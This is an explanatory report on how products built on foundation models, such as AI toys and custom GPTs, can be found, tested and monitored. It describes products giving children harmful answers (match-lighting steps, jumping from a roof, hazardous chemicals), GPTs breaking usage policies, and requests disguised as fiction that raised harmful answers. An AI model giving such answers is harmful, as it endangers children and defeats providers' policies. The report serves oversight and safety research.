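# Monitoring what third-party products built on foundation models do

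## Who can see what in a product built on someone else's model

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many different products run. A handful of companies, called model providers, make these models and sell access to them, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Other companies, called application developers, use the models to build products such as talking toys, homework tutors, companions and coding tools. The developer's software sends text to the model through an API (application programming interface), gets text back and passes it on to the end user, the person using the product. Each provider publishes a usage policy, a set of rules on permitted uses that application developers must follow.

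Products built on someone else's model are hard to monitor after release because the people who know what a product is are usually not the ones who can see its conversations. The model provider receives the conversations but often doesn't know what the product is. Buyers know what it is but can examine only their own conversations.

Toys are a convenient example because they are simple and anyone can buy them. In November 2026, a coalition of child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499 (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026). In Britain, campaigners found at least 28 on sale with no evidence of safety testing (Mortimer, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, 2026).

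### From the toy to the model and back

Suppose a five-year-old asks a plush rabbit where the matches are.

An AI toy has to record a child's question before a model can answer it. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report by the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, tested three working toys that each record differently. One records only while the child holds down a button. Another waits for a wake word and keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops talking. The third records everything in earshot whenever it is on. The family in the room knows the product better than anyone else, because they see the age on the box, hear the voice, and see what the child does after hearing the answer. But they don't know what the same toy tells other families, and they often can't find out which model it runs on. The maker of the Miko 3 robot, for example, didn't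 name the model on the packaging or the product page.

Next the speech has to become text, which can involve another company. Curio, which makes a talking rocket, says it transcribes each recording and promptly deletes the audio. But it uses an outside transcription service, so Murray and colleagues think the recording probably leaves the toy before it is deleted. A transcription company could log the child's voice and words, but it wouldn't learn the toy's answer unless it also turned the reply into speech. Outsiders mostly have to piece this together from privacy policies. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) criticised toy sellers for disclosing little about how they collect, transmit, keep and use children's data.

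The text then reaches the application developer's server. A security lapse at Bondu, a toy company, showed what such a server can hold. In January 2026 two researchers found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's administrators' panel. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) lists what was there: the transcript of every conversation, each child's name and birth date, the names of family members, likes and dislikes, the goals that parents had set for the child, and the toy's location, estimated from its internet address. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) put the number of exposed chat logs above 50,000. Bondu took the panel offline within ten minutes of receiving the researchers' report.

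For every request, the server typically combines the child's new question with standing instructions, any background the developer chooses to add and some of the earlier conversation. Bondu's software, as far as Thacker could tell, added the child's profile and previous conversations. In *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), a study in which young children designed and tested AI toys, the server sent the twelve most recent messages and a running summary of everything before them. The toy's photograph appeared on the child's screen but was never sent to the model. Nobody further along can learn from the request what the developer left out.

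Only the application developer has both the product and all of its conversations. Even the developer can't be sure who is speaking, which could be an older brother or a journalist, or what happened in the room afterwards. It also has a commercial reason not to look very hard, since any faults it finds are its own.

The request may now go straight to the provider or pass through an intermediary (a cloud host, gateway or reseller). In *Safe beyond sale*, an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) call both cloud companies and model makers "hosts", since either can supply a model to developers. An intermediary can log how much traffic each customer sent to each model and, depending on the contract, the text as well. It may know no more about the rabbit than the provider does, and the provider may know only the intermediary's identity.

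The provider receives each request with an account, a time and the assembled text. It can log these and the model's answer unless the customer has a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps neither requests nor answers. The provider may learn very little from the account itself. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that PIRG tried signing up as a developer with five providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use the model, or whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated talking teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each.

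The provider of the model behind a talking plush rabbit may see only an email address and a stream of text. If the developer's instructions describe a plush rabbit talking to a five-year-old, the provider can read that, but the instructions may only call for short, cheerful answers. Thousands of children may also use the same account, and the provider can't reliably tell them apart unless the developer attaches a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user.

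The model's answer returns by the same route, and the developer may filter it on the way. OpenAI offers developers tools for detecting harmful content, but the toymaker FoloToy told PIRG that it uses its own moderation system, according to Futurism's *Toys With Emotions*. The provider's logs contain what the model produced, which may differ from what the toy said, so an alarming answer in them may never have reached a child. The customer hears only the final answer and can't tell whether the model, the instructions or a failed filter caused a problem.

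Sometimes the product maker and the model developer contradict each other. Alilo, which sells a talking bunny, states on its packaging and in its manual that the toy uses ChatGPT, and Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. But OpenAI told NBC News that neither company was a customer, in a story quoted by the blog post *AI toys for kids* (2025). Landymore listed possible explanations for a similar contradiction at FoloToy. The toymaker might be lying, it might have opened a new account under another name, or it might be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without OpenAI's involvement. It might also be getting access through an intermediary. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, and it isn't obvious that OpenAI could either, since a new account under another name or an intermediary would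 leave nothing under the toymaker's name in OpenAI's records, and an open-weight model would leave no record there at all.

A reliable list of which products run on which models would remove much of this confusion. Stein and Dunlop want hosts to give regulators this information, and they point out that card companies already send anonymised payment data to Britain's Office for National Statistics. When they wrote in 2024, the only sources were surveys and data on online activity, and they attributed the hosts' reluctance to share it to competition and privacy. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Tanjaya and Pratt also want companies to include information on downstream applications in the usage data they share.

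### Three kinds of trouble

It is easy to say "misuse" and mean quite different things, which different people are in a position to notice.

Sometimes a product misbehaves with honest users. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) reports that 27% of outputs from three toys, tested on accounts set to ages 6 to 13, were inappropriate for children. In PIRG's 2026 tests, two of seven toys gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Buying the product is a reasonable way to find such faults, because any customer might run into them. The model provider may have a record of the same outputs without knowing that they came from a toy.

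In other cases the product is sound and an end user misuses it. Someone might ask an ordinary coding assistant for help breaking into a company's network. A tester who buys the assistant can learn whether it would comply with such a request, but not whether anyone has made one. Finding that out requires examining other people's conversations. Stein and Dunlop note that some application developers already scan chats to find and close the accounts of state-backed hackers. They also warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI would limit political freedom, and I think anyone arguing for this kind of monitoring has to count that as a harm.

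Some products are forbidden outright. Google bars developers from using its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claim to use Google's Gemini, as Landymore reported. Every conversation with such a toy could be harmless, and the text may never reveal that the user is a child. But anyone who sees a shop listing that mentions both "ages 3 and up" and "Gemini" can spot the violation, provided the seller is telling the truth about the model. OpenAI permits several toymakers to build on its models, so one provider may allow a toy that another forbids.

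Reviewers often can't tell from a transcript alone what kind of problem they are looking at. A sexually explicit exchange in a toy's logs could come from a curious child using a failing toy, an adult amusing himself, or a PIRG researcher testing the toy's safety. Each case calls for a different response, and in the researcher's case the right one is to repair the toy and leave the account alone.

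### Why testing the model beforehand does not settle the matter

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and a literature review, concludes that providers' pre-release tests of their models are useful but can't establish on their own that the products built on a model are safe. This is largely because developers make further changes after the provider has tested the model. A developer writes the instructions, connects tools such as web search, perhaps trains the model further on its own data, and chooses an audience. The institute found that even small changes of this kind can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably and may override its built-in safety features.

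Whether an answer is good can depend entirely on the audience. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. The same instructions would help an adult with a camping stove, so they should pass a test of the bare model.

The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 asked for no sales until independent tests show that the toys are safe. Testing the finished product before it goes on sale would probably have caught the panda, but products of this kind keep changing after the sale. Bondu's staff could update a toy's firmware remotely, and buyers of FoloToy's Kumma bear could switch it to a different model through a web page. Even thorough testing before sale can't reveal what end users will later try to do with the product.

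Official bodies have reached a similar view but have not settled on methods. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI systems after deployment. It found repeated calls for more guidance on how to do this, including on field studies and incident monitoring.

### The methods, and how to compare them

Outsiders can crawl shops, app stores and websites to find products, then make test purchases, obtaining and using a product as an ordinary customer would to record its behaviour. Providers can study their usage records with classifiers, programs that label a request or an answer as, for example, a likely breach of policy. They can also group similar conversations into clusters, which may reveal uses that nobody thought to look for but can also leak private details. Incident databases and legal reporting duties collect reports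 of harms that somebody has already noticed. Providers can also enforce the terms of API access, with measures that range from asking questions at sign-up to cutting a developer off.

Five yardsticks make these methods comparable. The numbers here are invented.

- Coverage is the share of products, or of their use, that a method can observe at all. If 200 talking toys are on sale and a crawler reads only the shops that list 120 of them, its coverage is 60%.
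- Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If a classifier raises 50 alarms and 40 of them concern real misuse, its precision is 80%.
- Recall is the share of misuse that the method finds. If the traffic it examined contained 100 cases and it found those 40, its recall is 40%.
- Detection delay is the time from the start of a misuse to the moment someone able to act knows of it. If the misuse begins on 1 March and the provider learns of it on 15 April, the delay is 45 days.
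- Cost is the money and labour the method takes. Ten toys at $100 each, plus 30 hours of testing at $40 an hour, come to $2,200, or $220 per toy.

Coverage depends heavily on whether one counts products or use. Suppose one of the 200 toys has 100,000 owners and each of the other 199 has 100. A method that observes only the popular toy covers 0.5% of the products but, if all owners use their toys equally, about 83% of the use. The method is adequate for estimating what most children hear, but it would miss an obscure toy that should not be on sale.

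Recall, as defined here, applies only to what a method can observe, so a method with high recall can still miss much of the misuse. With 60% coverage and 40% recall, a method finds 24% of all misuse (0.6 × 0.4) if misuse is equally common where the method can't look. That assumption seems optimistic, since a developer with a forbidden product has every reason to sell it where it won't be observed.

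A classifier's precision falls when misuse is rare. If 100 of a million conversations are misuse, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision is below 1%. Somebody then has to pay people to review the flagged conversations, or set a stricter threshold and miss more misuse.

Recall is probably the hardest of the five to measure, because it requires counting the misuse that nobody found. Researchers can plant known cases and see how many the method detects, but they can only plant the kinds of misuse they have already thought of.

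## Finding the products by crawling stores and websites

No public register lists the products that run on foundation models, so anyone who wants to monitor them from outside first has to compile a list. This is usually done by crawling, which means using a program to download pages from app stores, chatbot marketplaces and code-sharing sites. A crawl can cover hundreds of thousands of products in a few days at little cost. It shows that a product is being offered and what the seller claims about it, but much less about how the product behaves or who uses it.

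### Building the list

Most crawls start from a few search words. For *LM-Scout*, Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) looked for Android apps that use language models by searching Google's Play Store for terms such as "chatbot" and "digital assistant", then following the "Similar apps" links until no new apps turned up. This missed some popular apps, which they added by hand from news reports. They also trained a classifier to pick out likely apps by their descriptions and ran it over AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps. The classifier produced 3,859 candidates, and they checked by hand only those with more than a million downloads. The final list, from all three sources, had 181 apps.

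*LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) started from the whole archive instead. About 2.3 million of the archive's 23.3 million apps were still on Google Play. The team searched those apps' descriptions for a long list of terms, from "AI" to "facial recognition", then used ChatGPT to filter out apps that mentioned AI but didn't depend on it. This left 15,517 apps.

Code repositories offer better evidence because anyone can read how an app calls its model. They include fewer products, though, since many commercial developers never publish their source code. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) covers 149 Android apps from the code-sharing site GitHub.

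The same product often appears in different stores or under a changed name, so the crawler needs an identifier more stable than a name to tell entries apart. Android apps have package names, and each chatbot in OpenAI's GPT Store has a unique code in its web address. For each entry, the researcher saves the description, the developer's name, the date and the privacy policy, since any of these may change.

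### Which model is underneath

The easiest evidence of which model a product uses is the seller's own statement. For example, Liu and colleagues quote the store description of an app called Wise AI Chatbot, which names ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. But these statements may be unreliable, because naming a famous model helps sell a product. OpenAI has denied that two toymakers that named it were its customers.

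Code is harder to fake, and researchers can download an Android app and take it apart. Liu and colleagues' tool searches the code for signs such as the web address api.openai.com, then uses a language model to identify what each unfamiliar component does. It found 242% more AI apps than an earlier tool that matched fixed keywords in the code, so the keywords probably missed most AI apps. However, more than half of the components it found were for computer vision tasks, such as recognising objects in photos, which often need no foundation model. A list of AI apps is therefore much broader than a list of products built on foundation models.

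Researchers can also watch where an app sends its data. If the app contacts the model provider directly, the address identifies the provider, but if it contacts the developer's own server, which then calls the model, an observer sees only the developer's address. Ibrahim and colleagues associate direct connections with security flaws, so a carefully built product probably reveals less about its model than a careless one. The address also identifies only the company receiving the data, which may be an intermediary that substitutes another model.

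On some platforms, developers can declare which models their applications use. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) used such declarations to map 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and applications. Only 2,008 of the applications named any model, and together these named 2,975 models. Many models on the site are fine-tuned, meaning that somebody trained an existing model further. A crawler traced each model's ancestors and descendants. By July 2025 the collection held 109,211 models, and 98,436 of them (90.1%) descended from 161 models.

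The 90% figure counts models, not products, so it doesn't show that 90% of AI products run on 161 models. Most of the 109,211 models are in the collection only because they are related to a model that some application used. The method also exaggerates the concentration, since one widely adapted model adds thousands of descendants to the collection. The declarations point to models with pages on Hugging Face, so they probably leave out most of the closed models that developers can reach only through an API.

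An outsider who learns of a fault in one model can look up the applications that may share it, except for the 48% whose developers declared no models.

### Custom GPTs and the data they pass on

A lot of this research is on OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers custom GPTs. These are versions of ChatGPT that people have set up for a particular purpose with written instructions, uploaded files or connections to outside services, called actions. They run on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* says that builders cannot view users' conversations. The model provider therefore has both the product and the conversations, while the developer has only the product, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

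*Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) examined what GPTs can send to outside services and whether their privacy policies disclose it. The GPT Store displays only some GPTs and has no full index, so the researchers scraped GPTStore.ai, an independent website that lists them. Over three days in April 2024, they collected 96,521 links, from which they retrieved 85,478 public GPTs. They then added BeeTrove, an existing dataset with 334,348 entries, and removed duplicates, which left 343,122 GPTs.

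The overlap between the two lists probably makes their coverage look more complete than it is. If neither list contained duplicates of its own, about 76,700 GPTs were on both, which is 90% of those the researchers scraped. If the scraped GPTs were a random sample of all GPTs, BeeTrove would hold about 90% of the total, the total would be around 373,000, and the combined list would be nearly complete. But people had created more than three million GPTs by January 2024. Many of these were presumably private, so no crawl could find them. The two lists probably also favoured the same well-known GPTs, so they could overlap heavily while missing many of the same lesser-known ones.

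Only 8,192 of the GPTs had an action, and the researchers could reliably extract the details from 5,286. An action's specification lists its parameters, the named fields (such as a city or an email address) that ChatGPT fills in from the conversation and sends off. Of the 44,102 parameters, the researchers labelled 775 by hand and trained a classifier on those to sort the rest.

About 35% of the parameters (15,392) could carry sensitive or identifying data. Of these, 779 were for passwords and 98 for medical history, but two-thirds were for web addresses, the user's language, or text from the conversation. The conversation fields seem the most worrying of these last three, because a user may have typed anything.

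The researchers then compared each GPT's parameters with the privacy policy its builder had linked to. They rated the disclosure complete for 792 GPTs, or 15%. Another 43% had partial disclosure, and 38% had no working policy or one that mentioned none of the relevant data. The 15% is a share of GPTs, many of which used the same policy, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of privacy policies.

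The 15% figure overstates how well builders disclose the personal data they ask for. In 753 of the 792 cases, the researchers found no personal data in the parameters, so there was nothing to disclose. Only 39 GPTs both asked for personal data and fully disclosed it. Some builders had linked to Google's privacy policy, and others to a Canadian government website.

A specification shows what a GPT can send, which may differ from what it does send. To check, the researchers copied three actions, ran them on their own servers and looked at what arrived. One action requested the user's original text with names and other sensitive details masked, but the full text arrived unmasked. Another requested a location and received only what the user had typed, with nothing added from the user's internet address. Three cases are too few to generalize to all 5,286, but they suggest that the specifications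 are a reasonable guide to the data flow. The specifications don't show what a GPT will tell its users, so that has to be tested, as other researchers did with 782 GPTs.

Carrillo and colleagues also had conversation counts, which are about the closest a crawl can get to measuring use. The GPTs that could send a user's CV to an outside service had 972,649 conversations in total. The count doesn't measure how many people took part or how many of them shared a CV.

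Independent indexes such as GPTStore.ai go out of date. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service*, found one index that listed only two of the three outside services behind a PDF assistant. Their own tool, GPTs-ThirdSpy, opens each GPT's page in the official store, records the domain name of each outside service shown in the privacy settings, and saves the privacy policy linked there. The team ran it on two Macs for the 500 most popular GPTs and found that 409 used no outside service, 79 used one and 12 used more.

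Yan and colleagues also write that 109 GPTs used outside services, which doesn't fit those counts. The 109 is probably the number of service domains, since they give the same figure for the domains. They were able to open the privacy policies of 92. One of the dead links was a placeholder that the builder had never replaced.

By these counts, 18% of the popular GPTs used outside services, compared with 2.4% in Carrillo and colleagues' much larger collection. The two teams collected their data at different times, but popularity seems a more likely explanation for the difference. A sample of popular GPTs is a good guide to what most users encounter, but it represents the store as a whole poorly.

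### After the GPT Store

The marketplace in these studies is about to close. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, with a standard date of 11 December 2026 and a later date of 11 February 2027 for some workspaces. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish them. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says details may vary by plan. It encourages builders to move to plugins, which combine instructions and connected apps, but says that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement plugin. Some products that were once listed publicly may therefore continue where a crawler cannot find them.

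OpenAI wants to turn ChatGPT into an app store, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026). Its directory lists ChatGPT apps, which are made by outside companies and run inside a chat. For *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) crawled the whole directory on 4 May 2026 and found 888 apps. They saved each app's published metadata and, where available, the code for the part that appears on the user's screen.

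The team used the creation dates in the metadata to reconstruct the directory's growth from 122 apps in December 2025. Any app that OpenAI had removed before May would be missing from this history, and those apps may be the most interesting to someone looking for misuse. The dates also show how quickly a list goes out of date, since the directory gained 369 apps in March alone. Someone who crawls it every three months will learn of a new app about six weeks late on average.

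The rest of each app runs on its developer's server, where a crawler can't read the code. Even the visible code doesn't fully show what an app sends to the model, because some apps assemble their messages while they run. Wang and colleagues conclude that reviewers cannot predict what such an app will send by reading its code before publication.

The developers' servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. An MCP server describes its tools and the inputs each one expects, so researchers could probably repeat much of Carrillo and colleagues' work on parameters wherever a server is open. Finding the servers is harder. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) searched a directory called Smithery by keyword and found 1,869 distinct server addresses. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) combined directories, package registries, public logs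 of website certificates and settings files that programmers had left on GitHub, and had 332,130 addresses in November 2026. MCP's growth is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

A wider search also collects more invalid entries. About 30% of the package names that Pouryousef and colleagues collected had no released software. The crawler for *MCP-Eco* (2026), a similar dataset, marks ambiguous evidence as unconfirmed, which seems sensible.

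Pouryousef and colleagues looked for advertisements by reading server listings and by calling the tools on open servers with harmless test queries. They confirmed advertisements in the answers of 226 servers. A crawl that read only the descriptions would have missed 84 of these, more than a third, because their descriptions had no confirmed sign of advertising. Another 353 servers showed advertising in their descriptions but had no confirmed advertisements in their answers, perhaps because the test queries didn't trigger any.

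### Blocked crawlers and closed servers

Pouryousef and colleagues crawled only 41 of the 155 directories they identified. The others required a login, had gone offline, duplicated another directory or blocked crawlers. Of the 332,130 server addresses, 101,363 gave the researchers access and 159,724 required credentials.

The GPT Store has strict measures against scraping too. Yan and colleagues worked around them, and their paper doesn't discuss whether OpenAI's terms allow this. A university team might accept that risk for a single study, but a consumer group or regulator that needs to crawl the store every month would rely on access that OpenAI could cut off at any time. Wang and colleagues were more careful, and requested only material that any user would receive when connecting to an app. Pouryousef and colleagues used only tools that appeared to be read-only, and avoided requests that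 might bill an advertiser for a click.

### What keyword searches leave out

A keyword search finds only products that sellers describe in the expected words. Liu and colleagues filtered apps by description first, so their 15,517 apps would not include a homework helper whose description never mentions AI, even if its code plainly called OpenAI. A seller with something to hide can leave out any mention of AI. Searching for the name of a model is even less reliable, because many sellers, like the maker of the Miko 3 robot, don't give one.

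The search terms also reflect what the researchers already have in mind. Searching for "chatbot" and "digital assistant" will find companions and general helpers, but probably not a tarot reader or an expenses checker that runs on the same model. Following "similar apps" links widens the search, though the links tend to lead to more products of the same kind. Language also limits what can be studied. Carrillo and colleagues had to leave 232 GPTs out of their disclosure analysis because the privacy policies weren't in English.

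Researchers can estimate how much a keyword search misses by drawing a random sample from the whole store and examining every sampled app, whatever its description. If they examine 1,000 apps and find 50 that run on a foundation model, and the keywords match 30 of those 50, then the search finds about 60% of such apps in that store. The work is tedious, and researchers may still miss apps that call the model through the developer's server.

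Sampling stores can't find products that were never listed in one. Companies often sell business software through sales staff and contracts, and the product is behind the customer's login. The vendor's website may advertise an AI feature, but a crawler can't see how a particular customer has set it up. Bots on messaging services such as Telegram may have no public listing. Users find them through an invitation or a shared link, so a crawler has to come across the same link.

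Devices are easier to find, because shops want people to see them, but researchers can collect less about them. A toy's software, for example, is inside the toy or on the maker's server, so unless the toy comes with a phone app, researchers have nothing to download and take apart. They have the shop listing, the privacy policy and perhaps some customer reviews. To learn much more, they usually have to buy the toy.

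## Testing products as an ordinary customer

A test purchase (also called mystery shopping) shows what a product will say to a customer, which shop listings and code rarely do. Almost anyone can make one, including a competitor, because it needs no help from the developer or the model provider. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reported that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had pretended to be teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex.

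### From a usage policy to a verdict

The steps are much the same for a toy and a chatbot.

1. Choose the products. A random sample from a crawler's list would be best, but most testers pick products that are popular or look suspicious, and their results then describe only those products.
2. Turn the policy into scripts. Usage policies are short and vague, so somebody has to write criteria that two people would apply in the same way. OpenAI's rule for custom GPTs was "We don't allow GPTs dedicated to fostering romantic companionship." Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, turned this into four prohibitions: posing as a romantic partner, romantic or sexual role-play, encouraging emotional dependence, and sustained affectionate language. The script consists of requests that might bring out such behaviour.
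3. Hold the conversations in the same app, website or toy that customers use, because the developer's instructions and filters may not apply anywhere else. Payment can matter too. For *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), researchers examined five companion apps at sign-up, again before subscribing and again afterwards.
4. Record every answer, with the date and the age on the account. Testers should make their own recordings, since Common Sense Media found unexplained gaps in the transcripts that AI toys gave to parents.
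5. Judge each answer against the criteria. People can do this for a few hundred answers. For thousands, researchers usually give the job to another language model, known as an AI judge.
6. Repeat the test, because the same question can get a different answer the next time, and because the product may change.

### Five questions for each of 782 GPTs

Rodriguez and colleagues automated the whole procedure for OpenAI's GPT Store. They chose three rules, on romantic companionship, other people's privacy and academic dishonesty, and searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". Their crawler collected 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes. Of these, 19 had no description and 20 failed for technical reasons, which left 782.

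For each GPT, OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote ten prompts based on the GPT's name and description. Five were direct, such as a request for the steps to build a tool that monitors someone without their consent. The other five were deceptive, such as a question about how a character in a story would impersonate a bank. The main experiment used only the direct prompts. A program typed them into ChatGPT's website, and GPT-4o judged the answers. A single violation was enough to label a GPT non-compliant.

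By that standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) broke the rules. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The overall figure depends on how many GPTs of each kind the search found, so it isn't an estimate for the GPT Store as a whole. Popular GPTs broke the rules about as often as obscure ones.

Some of the failures had little to do with the GPT's purpose. One widely used GPT, which its developer advertised for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request. A cybersecurity GPT gave guidance on monitoring tools when the prompt mentioned network administration, refused when the prompt included the target's lack of consent, and helped again when the prompt left out consent.

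The tests don't quite match the rules. OpenAI banned GPTs *dedicated* to romance, but one affectionate answer to a role-play request is weak evidence that romance is a GPT's purpose. A store listing for a virtual girlfriend is much better evidence. Similarly, an essay becomes academic dishonesty only when a student hands it in. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI has the final say on compliance.

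### Whether to blame the developer or the model

The team also sent the same prompts to ordinary ChatGPT, running first on GPT-4 and then on GPT-4o. This worked for 688 of the 782 sets of prompts. GPT-4 got the same verdict as the custom GPT in 640 cases, or 93%. In 34 cases the custom GPT failed and GPT-4 passed, and in 14 the reverse happened. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so customisation probably makes violations more likely, but not by much. On these prompts, 55.5% of the custom GPTs failed, compared with 52.6% for GPT-4. The results for GPT-4o were almost identical.

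Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations come from the underlying model. If so, an innocent study aid will also write essays because the model does, and its developer may struggle to prevent this. Removing the study aid from the store would achieve little, since plain ChatGPT would write the same essay. The model provider therefore seems to bear most of the responsibility for this kind of violation.

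The argument is weaker for romantic GPTs. The test prompts asked for romance, and the comparison counts it as the same failure whether ChatGPT goes along with the request or a GPT does so because its developer built it to be a girlfriend. Several romantic GPTs also linked to outside services that advertised similar chatbots, which the base models never did. The developers chose the persona and added the links, so they are responsible for both.

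The team emailed its evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and asked the team to report each GPT through a public form, which the team considered unworkable for so many GPTs. Two weeks later, seven of the GPTs the team had reported were gone.

The models and usage policies have changed since this test, and OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. The 58.7% figure is therefore out of date, though the method would work on other chatbots.

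### How far to trust an AI judge

Rodriguez and colleagues checked the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of one human annotator on 40 prompt-answer pairs. The two agreed on 39 (97.5%). With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's accuracy runs from roughly 87% to 99.6%.

Small errors by the judge matter here because a GPT fails if even one of its five answers is flagged. If the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of acceptable answers, a fully compliant GPT has a 0.975⁵, or 88%, chance of passing, so about 12% of compliant GPTs would fail. If the judge wrongly flagged 13% of acceptable answers, about half would fail.

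The judge probably did better than this on cybersecurity. Only 7.4% of those GPTs failed, and even if every failure was a false alarm, the judge would have wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of answers. That low rate is less reassuring about the academic GPTs, where the judge had to separate legitimate help from cheating.

Human judges also had trouble with the deceptive prompts. Three members of the team independently labelled 30 pairs, half from direct prompts and half from deceptive ones. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance agreement, was 0.826 for the direct prompts and 0.126 for the deceptive ones. If people can't agree on whether an answer about a fictional bank impersonator breaks a privacy rule, their labels can't be used to check an AI judge. This was one reason the team left deceptive prompts out of the main experiment, so the 97.5% applies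 only to direct prompts.

Leaving out deceptive prompts may have hidden some faults. In the team's trial runs, they never changed the verdict on a GPT that had passed the direct prompts. But the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later tested ChatGPT accounts for teenagers, and harmful answers rose to 82% once the researchers disguised their requests, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

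The team also used GPT-4o to write the prompts, to judge the answers and as one of the two base models in the comparison, so a blind spot in GPT-4o could affect both an answer and the judgment of it. A second judge model from another company would have been a useful check.

### How many questions are enough

If a product answers a share *p* of questions badly, and each question is an independent trial, the chance of seeing at least one bad answer in *n* questions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of answers are bad, a tester who asks five questions has only about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of seeing one.

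| Share of bad answers | 5 questions | 20 questions | 60 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% | over 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A short test that finds no faults therefore proves little. After five good answers in a row, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 good answers in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

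These calculations, if anything, overstate how much a short test can detect, because five prompts written from the same description probably resemble one another, and a filter that stops one may well stop the rest. On the other hand, Rodriguez and colleagues aimed their prompts directly at the forbidden behaviour, which should make a bad answer much more likely than in everyday use. Five prompts are enough to catch a virtual girlfriend chatbot that breaks the rule nearly every time.

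Using GPT-4o for the test cost $10.06, or a little over a cent per GPT. Writing the prompts cost $3.99 and judging the answers cost $6.07. The team estimates that a human reviewer who spent five minutes on each GPT would cost about $1.25 per GPT, or nearly $1,000 for all 782.

Time was a bigger constraint. ChatGPT allowed a paid account 50 messages every three hours, so one account would need almost ten days to send the 3,910 messages. At 59 questions per GPT, it would need about 115 days. A tester could open more accounts, but automating the website already broke OpenAI's terms of service. Rodriguez and colleagues admit this but argue that no official route existed and that the findings were in the public interest. They did not publish the part of their software that operates the website because they feared others would abuse it.

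### Talking to toys

Toys are slower to test, since somebody usually has to talk to them. Common Sense Media tested three: Grem, a plush alien made by Curio; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and the Miko 3 robot. Its researchers asked set questions and played freely with the toys. They took transcripts from Grem and Bondu and recorded Miko 3 themselves, then rated the answers against the organisation's rubric for what suits each age.

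The headline result, that 27% of outputs were inappropriate for children, is hard to interpret. Common Sense Media doesn't say how many outputs there were or how often two raters agreed. With 100 outputs, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way, and with 1,000 it would be about three. It also doesn't give separate figures for each toy, so one bad toy could account for most of the 27%. The 27% also comes from questioning that partly set out to find faults. Robbie Torney, who leads the organisation's AI assessments, spoke of inappropriate content "that we were able to elicit", as quoted in WCBM's *AI-enabled toy warning from Common Sense Media*.

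Common Sense Media nevertheless compares the 27% figure with a poll of parents, in which only 4% of those whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. It concludes that the actual rate is much higher. But the 27% is a share of outputs, while the 4% is a share of parents. If a quarter of what these toys say in ordinary play were unsuitable, most families would come across it in an afternoon. Either the everyday rate is far lower than 27% or parents aren't hearing what the toys say. The second is probably part of the explanation, since a third of the parents weren't sure whether their child's toy had said anything inappropriate.

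The individual examples are more useful, since one recording is enough to show that a fault exists. A tester using an account for an 8-year-old told Miko 3 about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The toy's suggestions included the roof and a window. Bondu explained the drug slang "420" on an account for a 6-year-old. It also flagged a series of statements about self-harm for parents to review, but in another exchange it gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without flagging anything.

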